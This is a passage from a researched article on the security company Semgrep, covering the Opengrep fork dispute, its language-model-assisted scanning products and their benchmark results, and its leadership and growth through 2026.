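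In their manifesto, Opengrep's backers objected to the new terms for the rules and to the loss of fingerprints and other features. They argued that such changes make developers hesitate to contribute to any open-source project that a company controls. They also wrote, incorrectly, that Semgrep had changed the engine's licence. According to Semgrep's documentation, the engine has been under LGPL 2.1 since the company began work on it in early 2020. That licence permitted Opengrep to copy the engine.

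O'Malley replied the next day. Codacy's *Opengrep vs. Semgrep* (2025) quotes him as saying that a small number of companies had been distributing the rules in breach of the Commons Clause. InfoQ's *Opengrep Forks Semgrep to Liberate Rulesets After License Change* (2025) reported that he also assured users the changes should not affect anyone "using Semgrep without bundling and reselling it". That fairly describes the rules licence, but a company that relied on the fingerprints lost them unless it logged in, even if it used the free engine only on its own code.

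The rivals had their own commercial reasons. According to Codacy, at least three of them had apparently built their code scanning on Semgrep. Martin Torp, a co-founder of the security company Coana, complained that most of the sponsors had never contributed a line of code, according to The Stack's *Semgrep “rug pull” triggers fork storm*. The backers' strongest point was that volunteers had written rules for a shared collection and the company then tightened the terms, though the old terms had not allowed resale either.

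Evans seems to have left the public argument to O'Malley. Delbare quoted "the founder" of Semgrep as saying that the original engine "is becoming obsolete", but did not name him, so the remark may not be Evans's.

Opengrep has remained active, reaching version 1.0.0 in March 2025 and version 1.31.0 on 15 October 2026, still under LGPL 2.1. In an October 2026 update, Codacy named Aikido, Amplify, Endor Labs, Kodem and Orca as current backers. The list, which may be incomplete, omits Arnica, Jit, Legit and Mobb, which helped to launch the fork. Codacy had used Semgrep's rules under a commercial agreement but switched to Opengrep in February 2026, so Semgrep lost at least one business partner to the fork.

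Three maintainers do most of the work on Opengrep. One of them, Mostrous, reported in *One year of Opengrep* that the project had 43 releases and 1.74 million downloads in its first year, and that ten security companies were using it in production. The maintainers had added Windows support before Semgrep did, and had made one of Semgrep's paid features free, the ability to follow untrusted data between functions in the same file. They had planned but not yet built cross-file analysis, so Semgrep kept its main technical advantage through that year. The manifesto had promised to place Opengrep under an independent foundation, but Mostrous's account of how the project was run did not mention one.

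### Adding language models to the rules

Semgrep was meanwhile building paid products that would be hard to copy in a fork of the free engine. Evans had first added a language model in 2023 with Semgrep Assistant, which assessed warnings the engine had produced. On 19 March 2026 the company launched Semgrep Multimodal, in which a model also helps find flaws.

Rules are good at catching known patterns, such as a password left in the code. They are much less useful when a flaw depends on what the programmer meant to allow. Suppose a website lets people delete files from their own projects:

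```
authorize(project_id, current_user)
delete_file(file_id)
```

The first line checks that the user may edit the project. The second deletes the file without checking that it belongs to that project. An attacker can therefore delete a stranger's file by sending its number along with the number of their own project. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

A simple rule could require a call to `authorize` before every deletion, like Evans's earlier example of a check on "super users". The code above would pass because it includes the call. A reviewer has to understand that the check protects the project but the deletion affects the file to see the mistake.

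Multimodal splits this work between the commercial engine and a language model. Semgrep's *Attackers Can't Have All the Advantage* (2026) describes how the engine first traces data from a user's request to sensitive operations, such as a database query, then passes the results to the model, which looks for missing permission checks along the way. Multimodal also sorts warnings by importance and proposes fixes.

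A model can make this judgement without the engine, but only if it reads the right part of the program. In the company's tests, models that had to search a whole project missed up to 90 per cent of its endpoints, the places where a program accepts outside requests. The engine can list the endpoints systematically and give them to the model one at a time.

Multimodal runs on Semgrep Workflows, a framework released the same day that also lets a customer's security team combine scans and model judgements in its own Python programs. In the Semgrep press release, Evans presented both products as a continuation of the company's bet on rules. He believed the teams closest to the code were still the best people to decide what security meant for their organisation.

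### Testing the claim of eight times more flaws

At the launch, Semgrep claimed that Multimodal found up to 8 times more true positives (real flaws) than language models alone, with 50 per cent less noise. It did not explain the test until 12 June, in *3.5x more true positives* (2026). Its researchers had identified the flaws in a set of open-source projects, then measured each system's recall (the share of those flaws it found) and precision (the share of its reports that were correct).

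| System | Precision | Recall | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT 5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, using Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, using Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

Claude Security is a competing product from Anthropic, which also makes the Opus models. Multimodal found about 3.5 times as many real flaws as Opus 4.8 did with a prompt alone. Earlier tests had put the advantage at 7 to 8 times, but Semgrep said it had since improved the prompt, which roughly doubled the number of flaws the models found without Multimodal. The launch figure therefore came from a comparison with models given a weaker prompt.

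The June results do not support the claim about noise. At these rates, in a project with 100 real flaws, Multimodal would find about 44 and raise 19 false alarms, while Opus alone would find about 13 and raise 5. Multimodal's reports are about as reliable as Opus's, but there are many more of them, so a security team would have more false alarms to dismiss.

In August the company ran a narrower test on IDOR flaws in four projects, using 275 places in the code that had been reviewed by hand. Semgrep (2026) reported that Multimodal found 59.9 per cent of the real flaws, compared with 13.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos was more precise, with 80.1 per cent of its reports correct, compared with 57.5 per cent for Multimodal. Testing for only one kind of flaw probably put Mythos at a disadvantage, because Semgrep could run it only inside Claude Security, which looks for many kinds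 at once.

Newer models did better on the same 275 places without Semgrep's engine. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2 per cent of the flaws with only a prompt, according to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). The best result for any model with additional tools was 72.2 per cent, less than twice as high. The two runs may have used different models, but the result suggests that the engine's value depends a good deal on how capable the model is without it.

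### Guardian and the agentic platform

The company's next products were for programmers who leave much of their coding to AI agents. Semgrep (2026) introduced Guardian on 23 June. It works inside the programmer's editor and scans every file an agent changes, so the agent can fix flaws before the code goes further. Before Guardian, most of the company's scans ran when a programmer submitted finished work. Speed matters more in the editor, and Semgrep said 95 per cent of Guardian's scans finished in under five seconds.

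On 28 July 2026, Semgrep released nine ready-made Agentic Workflows in public beta (Semgrep, 2026). Some look for one kind of flaw, such as flaws that allow database attacks, and others review a whole area, such as cryptography. They use the commercial engine to trace data and a separate tool, Mandoline, to extract the code that a model needs to read. A model such as Claude Opus then judges whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

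By 12 November 2026 the company was promoting an "Agentic AppSec (application security) Platform". Semgrep (2026) described its purpose as giving AI agents what they need to find and fix flaws as fast as agents write code. The company's AI products still included the engine that one founder had reportedly called nearly obsolete.

### Leadership and size in 2026

On 6 May 2026 Semgrep announced that Cathy Polinsky had joined as co-chief technology officer and vice president of engineering. She had worked at Salesforce, Shopify and Stitch Fix, and had twice been a chief technology officer. Polinsky took over the engineering organisation, including security research and technical support, while Dennison kept responsibility for technical direction, architecture and AI strategy. Evans said in the press release that the company needed someone who had "scaled an organization through exactly this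 kind of growth".

O'Malley's present role is less certain. InfoQ gave his title as chief product officer in February 2025, and no later confirmation has appeared.

Polinsky said she was drawn to Semgrep because tools that assess code should be independent of the laboratories building AI. Semgrep is independently owned, but its newer products need those laboratories' models, and it competes with their security tools. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, which OpenAI published on 16 April 2026, lists Semgrep as one of four initial recipients of credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits come from a $10 million commitment, and OpenAI did not say how much each recipient would get.

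OpenAI announced the grants as part of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with advanced security skills. Semgrep is not on OpenAI's separate list of organisations that had signed up to support the programme. Semgrep (2026) said its selection also included early access to such models, but OpenAI mentioned only the company's credits in its announcement.

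In May 2026 Evans said Semgrep was running more than 100 million scans a year. Yuan had given the same figure for 2024, so it is little use for measuring recent growth. Seven weeks after Evans's statement, the company reported that Guardian alone was running over 3 million scans a week, a rate of more than 150 million a year. Guardian scans code each time an agent edits a file, so its scan count is a poor measure of how many people use Semgrep.

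The number of customers is also unclear. In June 2026 the company claimed "hundreds" of security teams as customers, including those at Notion, Snowflake and Dropbox. Nagy, the engineer who spoke about Semgrep in 2020, had earlier mentioned more than 1,000 customers in an undated Anthropic case study, though he may have been counting smaller accounts. The company does not seem to have published a recent staff count.

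When Semgrep launched Agentic Workflows in July 2026, 01net's *Semgrep Launches Agentic Workflows to Automate Deep Vulnerability Hunting at Scale* quoted Evans as chief executive. There has been no sign of a change since.
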